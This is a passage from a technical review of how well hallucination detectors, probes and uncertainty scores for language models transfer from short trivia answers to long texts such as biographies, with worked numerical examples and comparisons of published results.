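These scores don't directly give the chance that a claim is wrong when the model endorses it, or right when it doesn't. Those chances also depend on the precision of the text. Take 100 claims of which 80 are true, with a Self-Known score of 50% and an invented Self-Unknown score of 60%:

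| | Model endorses the claim | Model doesn't endorse it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| False | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

In this example, 17% of the claims the model endorses are wrong (8 of 48), and 77% of the claims it declines to endorse are right (40 of 52), so deleting the claims it declines to endorse would mostly remove true statements. Even if the model rejected all 20 false claims, two thirds of the rejected claims would be right. The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict is the average of the two scores, which is 0.55 here. With a Self-Known score of 50%, it cannot exceed 0.75.

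For the more advanced models, both scores changed little with position while the number of false claims rose. A weak judge would barely detect such a drop in accuracy. With the scores in the example, a fall in precision from 90% to 70% would lower the share of claims it endorses only from 49% to 47%.

Tu and colleagues also propose a formula for estimating precision from the self-judgments:

precision = (1 − Self-Unknown) / (2 − Self-Unknown − Self-Known).

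The formula assumes that the share of claims the model endorses equals the share that are true. Its estimates came close to the human marks for ChatGPT, but the assumption fails easily. In the table above, the formula gives 44% instead of 80%. With a Self-Known score of 50%, it can't give more than 67% for any text, and for a perfect judge it gives zero divided by zero.

### Long outputs with an answer key

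Both studies relied mostly on automatic checkers, which mislabel some claims. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect predictor will have a measured AUROC of about 0.90 on a balanced set (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*). The paper avoids this problem with SALT, a benchmark of tasks in which a program generates both the question and the only correct output. The paper tests more than 50 models on it, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

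In one task, the model receives a string of DNA letters and must replace A with T, T with A, C with G and G with C. For ATGCCA, the answer is TACGGT. Each letter is a unit that counts as correct only if it matches the answer key at the same position. If a model drops the C and writes TAGGT, it gets three of its five letters right (the first, second and fourth), even though every letter it wrote is the right replacement for some letter in the input. Average precision on this task was just 37.8%. The other main tasks include multiplying matrices, tracing what a piece of code will output, and listing all the colours in a passage in order.

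Accuracy declined as the outputs went on, even though the model didn't have to recall facts about the world, because the prompt contained everything it needed. The selection of easy claims can't affect the results either, because the model loses marks if it skips a unit it finds hard.

To find out why, Amit and colleagues edited the models' unfinished DNA answers. They replaced some correct letters with wrong ones, or wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model rewrite a later letter. On average, adding errors lowered the chance that the later letter was correct by 23 percentage points, and correcting errors raised it by 12. Accuracy also fell with length, separately from the effect of earlier errors, but 95% of that decline came within roughly the first 67 letters.

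Errors therefore spread in this task, unlike in GPT-4o's biographies. One possible reason is that a model copying a long string keeps its place partly by comparing what it has written with the input, so wrong letters make it lose its place. A false birth date doesn't interfere with recalling someone's career in the same way. The edits were also larger, sometimes changing much of the preceding answer, while the biographies had only one altered sentence. As in SALT, errors may spread in long texts whose later statements build on earlier ones, such as proofs or financial calculations.

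### Confidence in each unit, and what reasoning does to it

Amit and colleagues calculated a confidence score for each unit from the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities ranked the units best. For example, if a model writes the matrix entry 135 as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the score is log 0.9 + log 0.6 = −0.62. Higher token probabilities give a score closer to zero. This method worked better than asking the models to judge the units or state their confidence in them.

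Even so, the scores were poor at finding errors within a single answer. When Amit and colleagues compared only units from the same output, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7. Ranking worked better for whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, than for single units. A reader could therefore use a predictor to find a suspicious row and still not know which number in it was wrong.

Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence less useful for ranking. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, where only one model in each pair was specially trained to reason. They also compared ordinary models with and without an instruction to work step by step. They report that reasoning raised precision by 78.2% and lowered AUROC by 23.3%, both in relative terms.

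The size of the second effect is uncertain. An appendix gives median drops in AUROC of about 5% for the reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompting and 11.6% for the two combined. If the AUROC started at 0.70, a 5% drop would leave 0.67, a minor loss, but a 23.3% drop would leave 0.54, which is close to useless.

The cause may be that Amit and colleagues scored only the tokens of the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A model that has worked out an entry in its reasoning may simply copy it into the answer, giving those tokens a high probability whether the entry is right or wrong. Any uncertainty would show up earlier, in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. Scoring those tokens as well would test this explanation. The same could happen with biographies if a model drafts its facts while reasoning and copies them into the text, but SALT has no task of that kind.

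## Error detectors trained on trivia answers, tested on long texts

A probe can also read the activations at each new token of a long text and flag a wrong name or date as soon as the model has written it. It detects errors rather than forecasting them. Training such a detector on long texts requires checking many thousands of details. Trivia questions come with an answer key, so training on them instead would save a lot of money if the detector also worked on long texts. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities*. Their trivia-trained probes did clearly worse on long texts than probes trained on long texts, and probably no better than the model's own token probabilities.

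### Labels for names, dates and citations

This study labels entities, meaning names, dates, quantities and citations. An entity is smaller than a claim in FActScore and has a fixed place in the text, so its label applies to particular tokens. FActScore rewrites a text into separate short sentences, which no longer line up with the tokens the model wrote.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, picked out the entities in each text, looked them up with web search, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels count as errors. An entity also had to be correct in the context of its sentence. In the invented biography of Ingrid Solvang, "1931" would be an error because she was born in 1934.

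The labels are usable but noisy. Human checkers who hadn't seen them agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 71% to 92%. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude marked 729 of these (81%) as errors, but it also flagged 16% of the entities it picked out in the unaltered parts. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out as entities. The tests on long texts score only the entities that Claude picked out, so errors like these don't count against the detector.

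The prompts came from LongFact and from LongFact++, a larger set that the researchers built. LongFact++ has about 20,000 questions on narrow topics in fields such as law, medicine and history, 1,000 requests for texts with references, 500 questions about court cases, and 500 biography prompts from Min and colleagues.

### A score for every token

The simpler of the two detectors is a linear probe. For token *i* it computes

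*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*),

where *h*ᵢ is the list of activations at that token, about 95% of the way through the model's layers, and σ is the function that KEEN uses to map a number to the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A high *p*ᵢ means that the token probably belongs to an error.

A labelled stretch of text, or span, is often longer than the error in it. Obeso and colleagues give the example "born in 2002". If the right year is 2004, "born in" and "20" are both correct, and the text only becomes false at "02". The activations at "20" can reflect doubt about the year but not the choice of "02", which comes later. Orgad and colleagues had already found that probes on short answers work best at the exact answer tokens. If a probe were trained to give every token in the span a high score, it would learn to react to harmless words.

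The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − *ω*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + *ω* Σₛ BCE(*y*ₛ, highest *p*ᵢ in span *s*).

BCE is the cross-entropy loss that Miftakhova and Zaytsev use, and *y* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers every token in the text, and the second covers the labelled spans. Suppose the date in "born in 2002" is wrong, and the probe gives the phrase's four tokens scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average loss per token is 1.58, because three of the scores are low. The loss for the span is only 0.11, because only the highest score counts. If the date is correct, the span's loss is low only when every token in it scores low.

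During training, *ω* rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from all the tokens at first and then increasingly from the most informative one in each span. The factor *c*ᵢ is 10 inside spans and 1 elsewhere, so that the many ordinary words don't outweigh the entities. At test time, an entity's score is again the highest score among its tokens.

The second detector adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable numbers inserted into the layers below the probe. These improve detection but also change what the model writes. When training did not limit this change, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 71% to 63%. A penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities restored accuracy to 71% and lowered AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

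### Detectors trained on both formats

For their main results, Obeso and colleagues trained their detectors on about 25,000 texts from five open models. About 3,000 of these were trivia answers and the rest were long texts. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The perplexity of a token is one divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

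| Detector | Trivia, 8B | LongFact, 8B | Trivia, 70B | LongFact, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Token entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Every method did worse on long texts, and the three uncertainty scores generally lost the most. A likely reason is that a long text usually has several true continuations. Only one year can correctly follow "Darwin was born in the year", so a low probability there suggests doubt, but a model could follow "She also wrote" with any of several real books, and a low probability may only mean that it had several correct options. Semantic entropy has the same weakness. The researchers computed it for an entity by cutting the text just before the entity and sampling ten continuations,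 so ten different true statements would give high entropy.

The way Obeso and colleagues built the trivia set also inflates these scores, which explains part of the drop from trivia to LongFact. For each question, they sampled five answers and kept the question only if all five were right or all five were wrong. This removed the questions that a model gets right only some of the time. On every correct item that remained, the model's answers agreed, which is almost the definition of low semantic entropy.

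Asking the model whether sentences from its own answers contained a hallucination worked badly on long texts, where the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia. The 70B model did better than the 8B model. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question helped only slightly, so poor prompting is probably not the main problem. Ordinary text would be harder still, because the test left out every sentence that mixed right and wrong entities, and such sentences are common in biographies.

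The linear probes did as well on a new source of prompts as on LongFact. They scored 0.86 and 0.87 on long answers to medical questions from HealthBench, while the uncertainty scores fell to between 0.60 and 0.67. The training data had no HealthBench questions, but it did cover medical topics, through LongFact++.

More surprisingly, the linear probes scored 0.85 and 0.86 on MATH, a set of competition problems, without any training on mathematics. The question-only probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did no better than chance on school maths with the same 70B model. The two tests used different problems, and a detector that reads the worked solution has much more information than one that reads only the question. Length may also have helped. Each solution's score was its highest token score, which tends to rise with the number of tokens, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

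### How many errors the best detectors catch

A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can still miss many errors in practice. With the threshold set so that 10% of correct entities triggered a false alarm, the detectors with adapters caught 68% of the errors on LongFact for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model. Perplexity caught 36% and 30%.

Suppose a biography has 40 entities and 4 of them are wrong. At a recall of 70%, the detector would flag about 2.8 of the errors and 3.6 of the 36 correct entities, so more than half of its flags would be mistaken. Perplexity, with a recall of 36%, would flag about 1.4 of the errors and the same 3.6 correct entities. A fact-checker could still save time by looking at the flagged entities first, but a reader who assumed that every flagged entity was wrong would often be misled.

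Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model as soon as any token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, this raised the 70B model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 28% to 50%. But it also reduced the share it attempted from 76% to 19% and lost more than half of the correct answers. The rule would work even worse on long texts. If the detector had a 10% false alarm rate and its mistakes were independent, a biography with 36 correct entities would have only a 2% chance of avoiding a false alarm.

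Some errors are false relations between real entities. For example, a biography might state that a scientist belonged to an academy that never elected her. Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase in such cases, such as one about an election to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946. But half of the labelled spans were at most five tokens long, and a detector built around single entities will often miss this kind of error.

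### Training on one format and testing on the other

In the transfer experiment, Obeso and colleagues used linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained some probes only on trivia answers and others only on LongFact texts, with several training set sizes and three runs at each size. They then tested all the probes on both formats.

On trivia, the probes trained on long texts scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia. On LongFact, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below those trained on long texts at every size. Training on more trivia improved them but didn't close the gap.

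Probes trained on trivia answers scored about 0.75 on long texts, assuming that probes trained on long texts came close to the main linear probe's 0.85. Perplexity scored 0.76 on the same test without any training. A developer with only trivia labels would therefore probably have gained nothing over the probabilities the model already computes.

Transfer from long texts to trivia may not have been very useful either. The main linear probe, which had seen trivia in training, scored 0.92 on trivia for this model, slightly below token entropy's 0.94. A probe trained only on long texts probably did no better. For the 70B model, the main linear probe beat token entropy on trivia by 0.11, so a transferred probe might be useful there, but the researchers ran the transfer experiment only on the smaller model.

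The asymmetry is also smaller than the two gaps suggest, because trivia scores are already near the top of the scale. Losing 0.05 from an AUROC of 0.92 would raise the share of misranked pairs from 8% to 13%, a relative increase of about 60%. Losing 0.10 from 0.85 would raise it from 15% to 25%, a relative increase of about 70%. The loss on trivia was less than 0.05, so the asymmetry is probably real, and studies that train models to express uncertainty have found a similar one. But it would be an exaggeration to say that probes transfer in only one direction.

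Changing the model reduced detector performance less than changing the text format did. When Obeso and colleagues ran a detector with adapters on long texts written by a different model, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of the other model's own detector. Ji and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their forecasts.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences between the trivia data and the long-text data. They used the same type of probe and training procedure throughout and varied the amount of data. At least five differences could explain the asymmetry, and they didn't test which one is responsible.

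First, the training sizes count texts rather than labels. A trivia answer has one labelled entity, while a long text may have dozens. If long texts averaged 30, then 2,000 of them would supply 60,000 labels, compared with 2,000 from the same number of trivia answers. A fairer comparison would match the number of labelled entities.

The single label also teaches the probe to ignore entities that don't answer the question, which is unhelpful in a biography, where no entity answers a question. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an old city in New England", only "Hartford" gets a label, and the loss treats "New England" as ordinary text that should score low whether it is right or wrong. The weight on ordinary text shrinks as *ω* rises, but the probe learns to ignore these entities early in training.

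Long texts also contain more kinds of entity than trivia answers, which are mostly names of people, places and works. The labelled entities in LongFact++ include measurements, page ranges in journals, numbers of patents and spans of years. A probe trained on long texts can learn how each kind of detail looks in the activations and which kinds are usually wrong. The main detectors did about equally well across the common types of entity, so they can't be relying only on the type. Nobody has published the same breakdown for trivia-trained probes, though it would be easy to do. If the lack of variety in their training explains their weaker results, they should do nearly as well as probes trained on long texts when judging names, but badly on quantities.

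The filter on the trivia questions is another possible explanation. The trivia-trained probes were trained only on facts that the model got right in all five attempts or in none. Long texts presumably contain many facts that the model gets right only some of the time, and a probe trained without such cases may rank them poorly.

Consistent labelling mistakes could also have created the gap between the two probes. Claude labelled both the long training texts and the long test texts, under instructions to mark obscure details it couldn't confirm as unverifiable. A probe trained on these labels can learn which correct details Claude tends to flag, and it scores higher on the test if it flags them too. This would give it an advantage over the trivia-trained probe, which had no chance to learn the pattern. Random mistakes in the test labels can't have created the gap, because they would pull both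 probes' scores towards 0.5 and make the gap look smaller.

Something like this may have happened. If 16% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.84 on a balanced set, yet the detectors with adapters reached 0.89 and 0.90. Either the labels are more accurate than the human check suggests, which is possible with a sample of 50, or the detectors partly predict Claude's mistakes. Relabelling 224 texts with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, raised the AUROC by about 0.01. This suggests that random errors had little effect, but two models from one company may well make the same mistakes. Testing both kinds of probe on a few hundred entities labelled by people would show how much of the gap remains.

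The last candidate is the surrounding text. The activations at a date in the fifth paragraph reflect everything before it, including headings, lists and hundreds of words on the subject. A trivia-trained probe has only ever read tokens that follow a one-line question. Its scores might shift up or down for a whole text while still ranking the entities within that text correctly. An invented example shows what this would do to the AUROC:

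| Text | Scores of correct entities | Score of the wrong entity | AUROC within the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Pooling the two texts gives eight right-wrong pairs. The wrong entity has the higher score in six of them, so the AUROC is 0.75, even though the probe scores the wrong entity highest within each text. The LongFact test pools entities from 1,000 texts. If such shifts between texts explain much of the gap, a trivia-trained probe would be more useful than its pooled AUROC suggests, because a reader usually wants to know which details in one text are wrong. Computing the AUROC separately for each text would show whether they do, and it needs no new labels.

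### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the trivia-to-long-text test with a label for each entity. The closest follow-up, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025), covers the easier direction. Using Qwen2.5-7B, Liang and Wang trained probes on the labelled long texts released by Obeso and colleagues and tested them on trivia. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.83 and a small neural network 0.92, which might mean that a more flexible probe transfers better. But the figures should be treated with caution. Perplexity scored 0.30 on the same trivia test, far below chance, whereas Obeso and colleagues had found 0.90 for the 8B Llama model. Liang and Wang scored single tokens rather than whole entities, which may explain part of the difference. Their table also gives identical accuracy and AUROC in every row, which is unlikely to be right.

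*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compares a probe that reads only the last token of an answer with a detector that reads every token and keeps the strongest value of each learned feature. The study trained and tested separate detectors for short and long answers, so it doesn't measure transfer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the last-token probe scored 0.88 on trivia, close to the other detector's 0.92. On LongFact answers of up to 256 tokens, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.78. Many probes for short answers read a single token, and this result suggests that they would lose accuracy on long texts even if they were trained on them. It can't explain the gap in the transfer experiment, where both kinds of probe read every token.

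Fujikawa and Sato gave each answer a single label. For LongFact, GPT-5 mini assigned that label without looking anything up. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the longer answers averaged 922 tokens, but only 69 of the at most 1,000 training texts were labeled as containing an error. Given how often models of this size get details wrong, the judge probably missed many small errors. Fujikawa and Sato caution that their short and long LongFact settings differ in prompts and in the share of errors as well as in length.

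Other kinds of probe have also transferred poorly to long answers. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), the probes scored close to chance on long answers after training on different datasets, though the result depended heavily on how the researchers graded the training answers.

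## Turning each claim of a long answer back into a short question

If correctness predictors work best on single facts, a long answer can be split into claims and each claim judged separately. Each claim then gets a single correctness label, like a trivia answer. This can't predict errors before the text is written, but it could find them afterward. In experiments, it works moderately well. But turning the claims into questions usually works worse than simpler ways of checking them, and predictors trained on short answers no longer outperform untrained ones.

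### Disagreement about a single claim

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended semantic entropy from short answers to biographies by turning each claim into a question, which keeps the topic fixed. Having the model write each sentence again doesn't work well, because the new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one described a profession, and the two would differ in meaning even if the model had both facts right.

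Their method splits the biography into claims. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, and the original model answers each question three times in as few words as possible. A smaller model then groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning. The claim's score is the average semantic entropy over the six questions. With four items per question, the entropy ranges from 0 if all four agree to 1.39 if all four differ.

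Take the false claim that the invented botanist Ingrid Solvang was born in 1931. The questions and answers here are also invented:

| Question | Three new answers | Group sizes, with the claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year was she born? | 1931, 1934, 1928 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| What was her date of birth? | 4 May 1931, 12 June 1934, 3 March 1928 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| In which decade was she born? | 1930s, 1930s, 1920s | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
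| In which century was she born? | 20th, 20th, 20th | 4 | 0 |
| Was she born before or after the Second World War? | Before, before, before | 4 | 0 |
| Where was she born? | Bergen, Bergen, Bergen | 3, 1 | 0.56 |

The average is 0.53. The questions about the exact year show that the model has no settled answer, but the questions about the century and the war are so easy that they dilute this signal. The question about the birthplace doesn't test the claim, and it adds 0.56 whether the claim is true or false, because "Bergen" can't match a statement about a year. Farquhar and colleagues consider question writing the main source of errors in their method.

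The researchers tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. They checked the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and marked 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True) that showed the model the new answers first. With so few claims, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of at least 0.08 either way, so the test is better evidence that the method can work on biographies than of how well it works. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a biography with 30 claims needs 540 new answers, plus the questions.

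A more basic problem is that the method measures whether the model has a settled answer, which isn't quite the same as whether it wrote the right one. Suppose the correct year is 1934, and the model wrote 1931 but answers "1934" all three times when asked. The entropy of the four answers is 0.56. If the model had instead written 1934 by luck and then answered 1934, 1931 and 1928, the entropy would be 1.04. The false claim would therefore be rated safer than the true one, even though the model answered correctly every time it was asked. The SLAQ results suggest that such slips aren't rare, since small models often got a fact right when asked about it alone but wrong in a combined answer.

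The method also misses errors that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. Repeated errors may become more important as models improve. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) tested several scores based on agreement between answers to TriviaQA questions. The best had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chauhan suggests sorting the claims in a biography by whether the model repeats them and how probable their tokens are, but does not test this.

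### Some claims make bad questions

A much larger comparison favours a simpler method. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies for 500 prompts. One set of methods turned each claim into a question and measured how well the model's answers agreed. Another had the model write the whole biography ten more times and measured how strongly the new versions supported each claim. The table gives the AUROC of the best variant in each set.

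| Model | Claim turned into a question | Claim compared with ten new biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The gap was similar for descriptions of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, where questions scored 0.56 to 0.59 and whole new texts scored 0.67 to 0.72. Asking the model for its confidence in each claim also worked better than the questions.

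Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to explain the poor results. If the question is what her profession was, "comedian" and "writer" are also correct, so different answers don't indicate an error. A question asking whether she was an actor contains the answer. The smaller the claim, the harder it is to find a question that has exactly one answer and doesn't give it away. A whole sentence listing all her professions makes a better question, and questions did about as well as the other methods when the researchers scored sentences. But a sentence can mix true and false claims, which is why sentences are split into claims.

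The instructions for the question writer in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) show the same difficulty. One example turns a claim about stock market speculation into "Did stock market speculation contribute to the Great Depression?" Another turns the claim that Abraham Lincoln is best known for leading the country through the Civil War into a question about his most significant contribution. A model could reasonably answer that question with the abolition of slavery and seem to contradict itself.

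The comparison is a little unfair to the original method. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, which Bouchard and colleagues think explains the original paper's better results, and asked six questions about each claim instead of one. Bakman and colleagues found that averaging over five questions nearly always improved on a single question. Still, generating ten new biographies takes far fewer calls to the model than generating 18 answers for each of 30 claims, and it doesn't require writing any questions.

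### Judging the claim as a sentence

A probe can also score the claim itself. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini split long answers into claims and rewrite each one as a sentence that makes sense alone, such as "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences." They fed each sentence to a model on its own and applied a probe to the activations at its last token. The probe gave the sentence about Vovin, which is false, a 48% chance of being true.

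Each probe was trained on claims from answers to LongFact questions and tested on biographies of 30 people from the FActScore data. An automatic checker supplied the labels. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC, first for biographies written by the model whose activations the probe reads and then for biographies written by GPT-4o mini.

| Model the probe reads | Training claims | That model's biographies | GPT-4o mini's biographies |
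|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,531 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,374 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4,204 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,469 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The probes beat semantic entropy and P(True), and roughly matched the best methods that sample many whole answers, with up to 100 times less computation. Han and colleagues attribute the improvement down the table to model size, but the larger models' probes were also trained on more claims, so the effect of size alone is unclear. From the smallest model to the largest, the AUROC rises by only 0.03 on biographies the models wrote themselves, but by about 0.08 on those written by GPT-4o mini.

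The labels for these probes come from long answers, so the probes aren't evidence that trivia training transfers. They do suggest a way to make transfer easier. Rewriting turns every claim, whatever kind of text it came from, into a short statement that ends in a full stop. Han and colleagues think this uniform format is one reason such simple probes work. A researcher could write trivia answers in the same form ("The capital of Connecticut is Hartford."), train a probe on them, and test it on claims from biographies. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would remove several of the differences that may have limited the trivia-trained probes of Obeso and colleagues.

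Subject matter would be an obstacle as well as format. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on LongFact had an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out LongFact claims but 0.75 on biographies. A probe trained on biographies fell further, from 0.86 on biographies to 0.71 on LongFact. Biographies cover a narrower range of facts than LongFact, and training on trivia questions might have the same weakness.

The probe can read a different model from the one that wrote the text. The 8B model's probe scored 0.77 on biographies by the 405B model, slightly more than the 405B model's own probe. It therefore can't depend on how the writing model arrived at a claim, and must use what the reading model has stored about the subject or general signs that a claim is implausible. This helps catch slips, since a model may have the right date stored even if it wrote the wrong one. It helps less when the writer has better information,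 and the probes scored only 0.55 to 0.63 on biographies by PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

### Adding questions to the training

Questions about claims can help train a detector even if they aren't the best way to test a claim. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to label claims from its own long answers as true or false, using training labels based on Google searches. Their method, RATE-FT, adds an explanation of each label and a question about each claim, with the correct answer, to the training data. For Solvang's false birth year, the added question might be "When was Ingrid Solvang born?", with the answer 1934.

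The table gives balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of true claims the detector accepts and the share of false claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the claim is true | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Probe on activations | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning on labels | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning on labels and explanations | 77.5% | 79.4% |
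| Fine-tuning on labels, explanations and questions | 79.6% | 80.9% |

The questions thus add 2.1 percentage points on LongFact and 1.5 on biographies. The LongFact test set probably had about 540 claims, so the gain there comes from about 11 of them. Using explanations and questions together improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about 3 points for each of three other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, so the combined effect is fairly well supported.

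It is less clear that the question format is responsible for the gain. Qin and colleagues tested whether any extra training data would help as much, but adding paraphrased claims to ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.8%. However, paraphrases contain no new information, while the questions about false claims come with corrections. If claims from the same long answer ended up in both the training and test sets, a correction could directly help with a test claim. Adding the same corrections as plain statements would be a better control.

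Qin and colleagues' probe also transferred less well than the results of Han and colleagues might suggest. When they trained it on LongFact and tested it on biographies, it scored 71.1%, slightly worse than asking the model directly. Fine-tuning on labels scored 74.7% in the same test. The test didn't include RATE-FT.

Qin and colleagues conclude that a model's "internal states" can't reliably separate true claims from false ones. They differ from Han and colleagues mostly in terminology, because they use "internal states" to mean the probability and entropy of output tokens, while Han and colleagues read hidden activations. Qin and colleagues tested probability and entropy on 446 claims, half of them false, and found that neither beat guessing, even when they counted only the tokens that name entities. Their explanation is that the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well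 as its content. For example, a model gives different probabilities to "Solvang was a botanist" and "By profession, Solvang was a botanist", though the two are equally true. The table above shows that a probe on hidden activations worked for Qin and colleagues too.

Their result is harder to reconcile with that of Obeso and colleagues, who got an AUROC of 0.76 on long texts from token probabilities. Obeso and colleagues measured these probabilities at each name or date in the original text, where they can reflect doubt about that detail. After a language model rewrites the claim as a separate sentence, the probabilities of the new tokens may no longer contain that information. If so, splitting the text into claims would destroy one of the signals that take the least compute to obtain.

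### What a separate claim leaves out

Rewriting a claim as a question also removes its links to other claims. In the Solvang biography, the description of the Halvorsen Prize only matters if she won it. If the prize existed and was for young scientists, a good detector would rate the description as correct even if she had not won. Readers would then see a reassuring score on a detail that does not belong in the biography. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not account for such links.

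The method of Farquhar and colleagues keeps some context by including the text written so far in the prompt for each new answer. *IUQ* (2026) scores a claim by the share of newly sampled answers that support it, then brings in context by adjusting the score if earlier claims in the text conflict with the model's knowledge. The theory is that a model is more likely to make errors after false statements. The adjustment may make little difference in biographies like those GPT-4o writes, where Zhao and colleagues found that planted errors led to few further errors, but it could help with texts such as proofs.

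### Predictors trained on short answers, applied to claims

Bakman and colleagues applied 19 methods designed for short answers to claims from 50 biographies and 50 LongFact answers by each of two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Two of the methods require training and, unlike the detectors described so far, were trained on short answers. SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes as input the activations at the last token of an answer, and the researchers trained it on trivia and school maths problems. LARS takes as input the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities, and its training data also included real search queries.

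Every method needs a question and an answer, so Bakman and colleagues compared three ways to supply them:

- Use the original prompt ("Tell me a bio of …") as the question and the claim as the answer.
- Write a new question for the claim and use the claim as the answer.
- Write a new question and have the model answer it again. If the new answer matches the claim, score the new answer. If it doesn't, give the claim the maximum uncertainty.

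Answering again generally worked best, and using the original prompt worked worst. Even so, the methods did noticeably worse on claims than on trivia.

Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, give AUROCs for many of the same methods, presumably including the same trained versions of SAPLMA and LARS. These are the closest thing to a test of trivia-trained predictors on the claims of a biography, though neither predictor learned from trivia alone. The results are for Llama-3-8B:

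| Method | Learned from | Trivia | Biography claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | Short answers and maths | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| SAPLMA | Short answers and maths | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | No labels | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | No labels | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Attention score | No labels | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The two trained methods were the best on trivia, but on biography claims they did no better than semantic entropy and worse than asking the model for its confidence. The same reversal occurred with GPT-4o mini, where LARS fell from 0.85 to 0.64 while stated confidence fell from 0.84 to 0.72. Cutting the text into claims therefore doesn't stop a predictor trained on short answers from doing worse on long text. The probe that Han and colleagues trained on claims from long answers scored 0.74 on biographies written by the similar Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies split and labeled claims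 differently, but the gap between their scores is about as large as the one Obeso and colleagues found between probes trained on trivia and probes trained on long texts.

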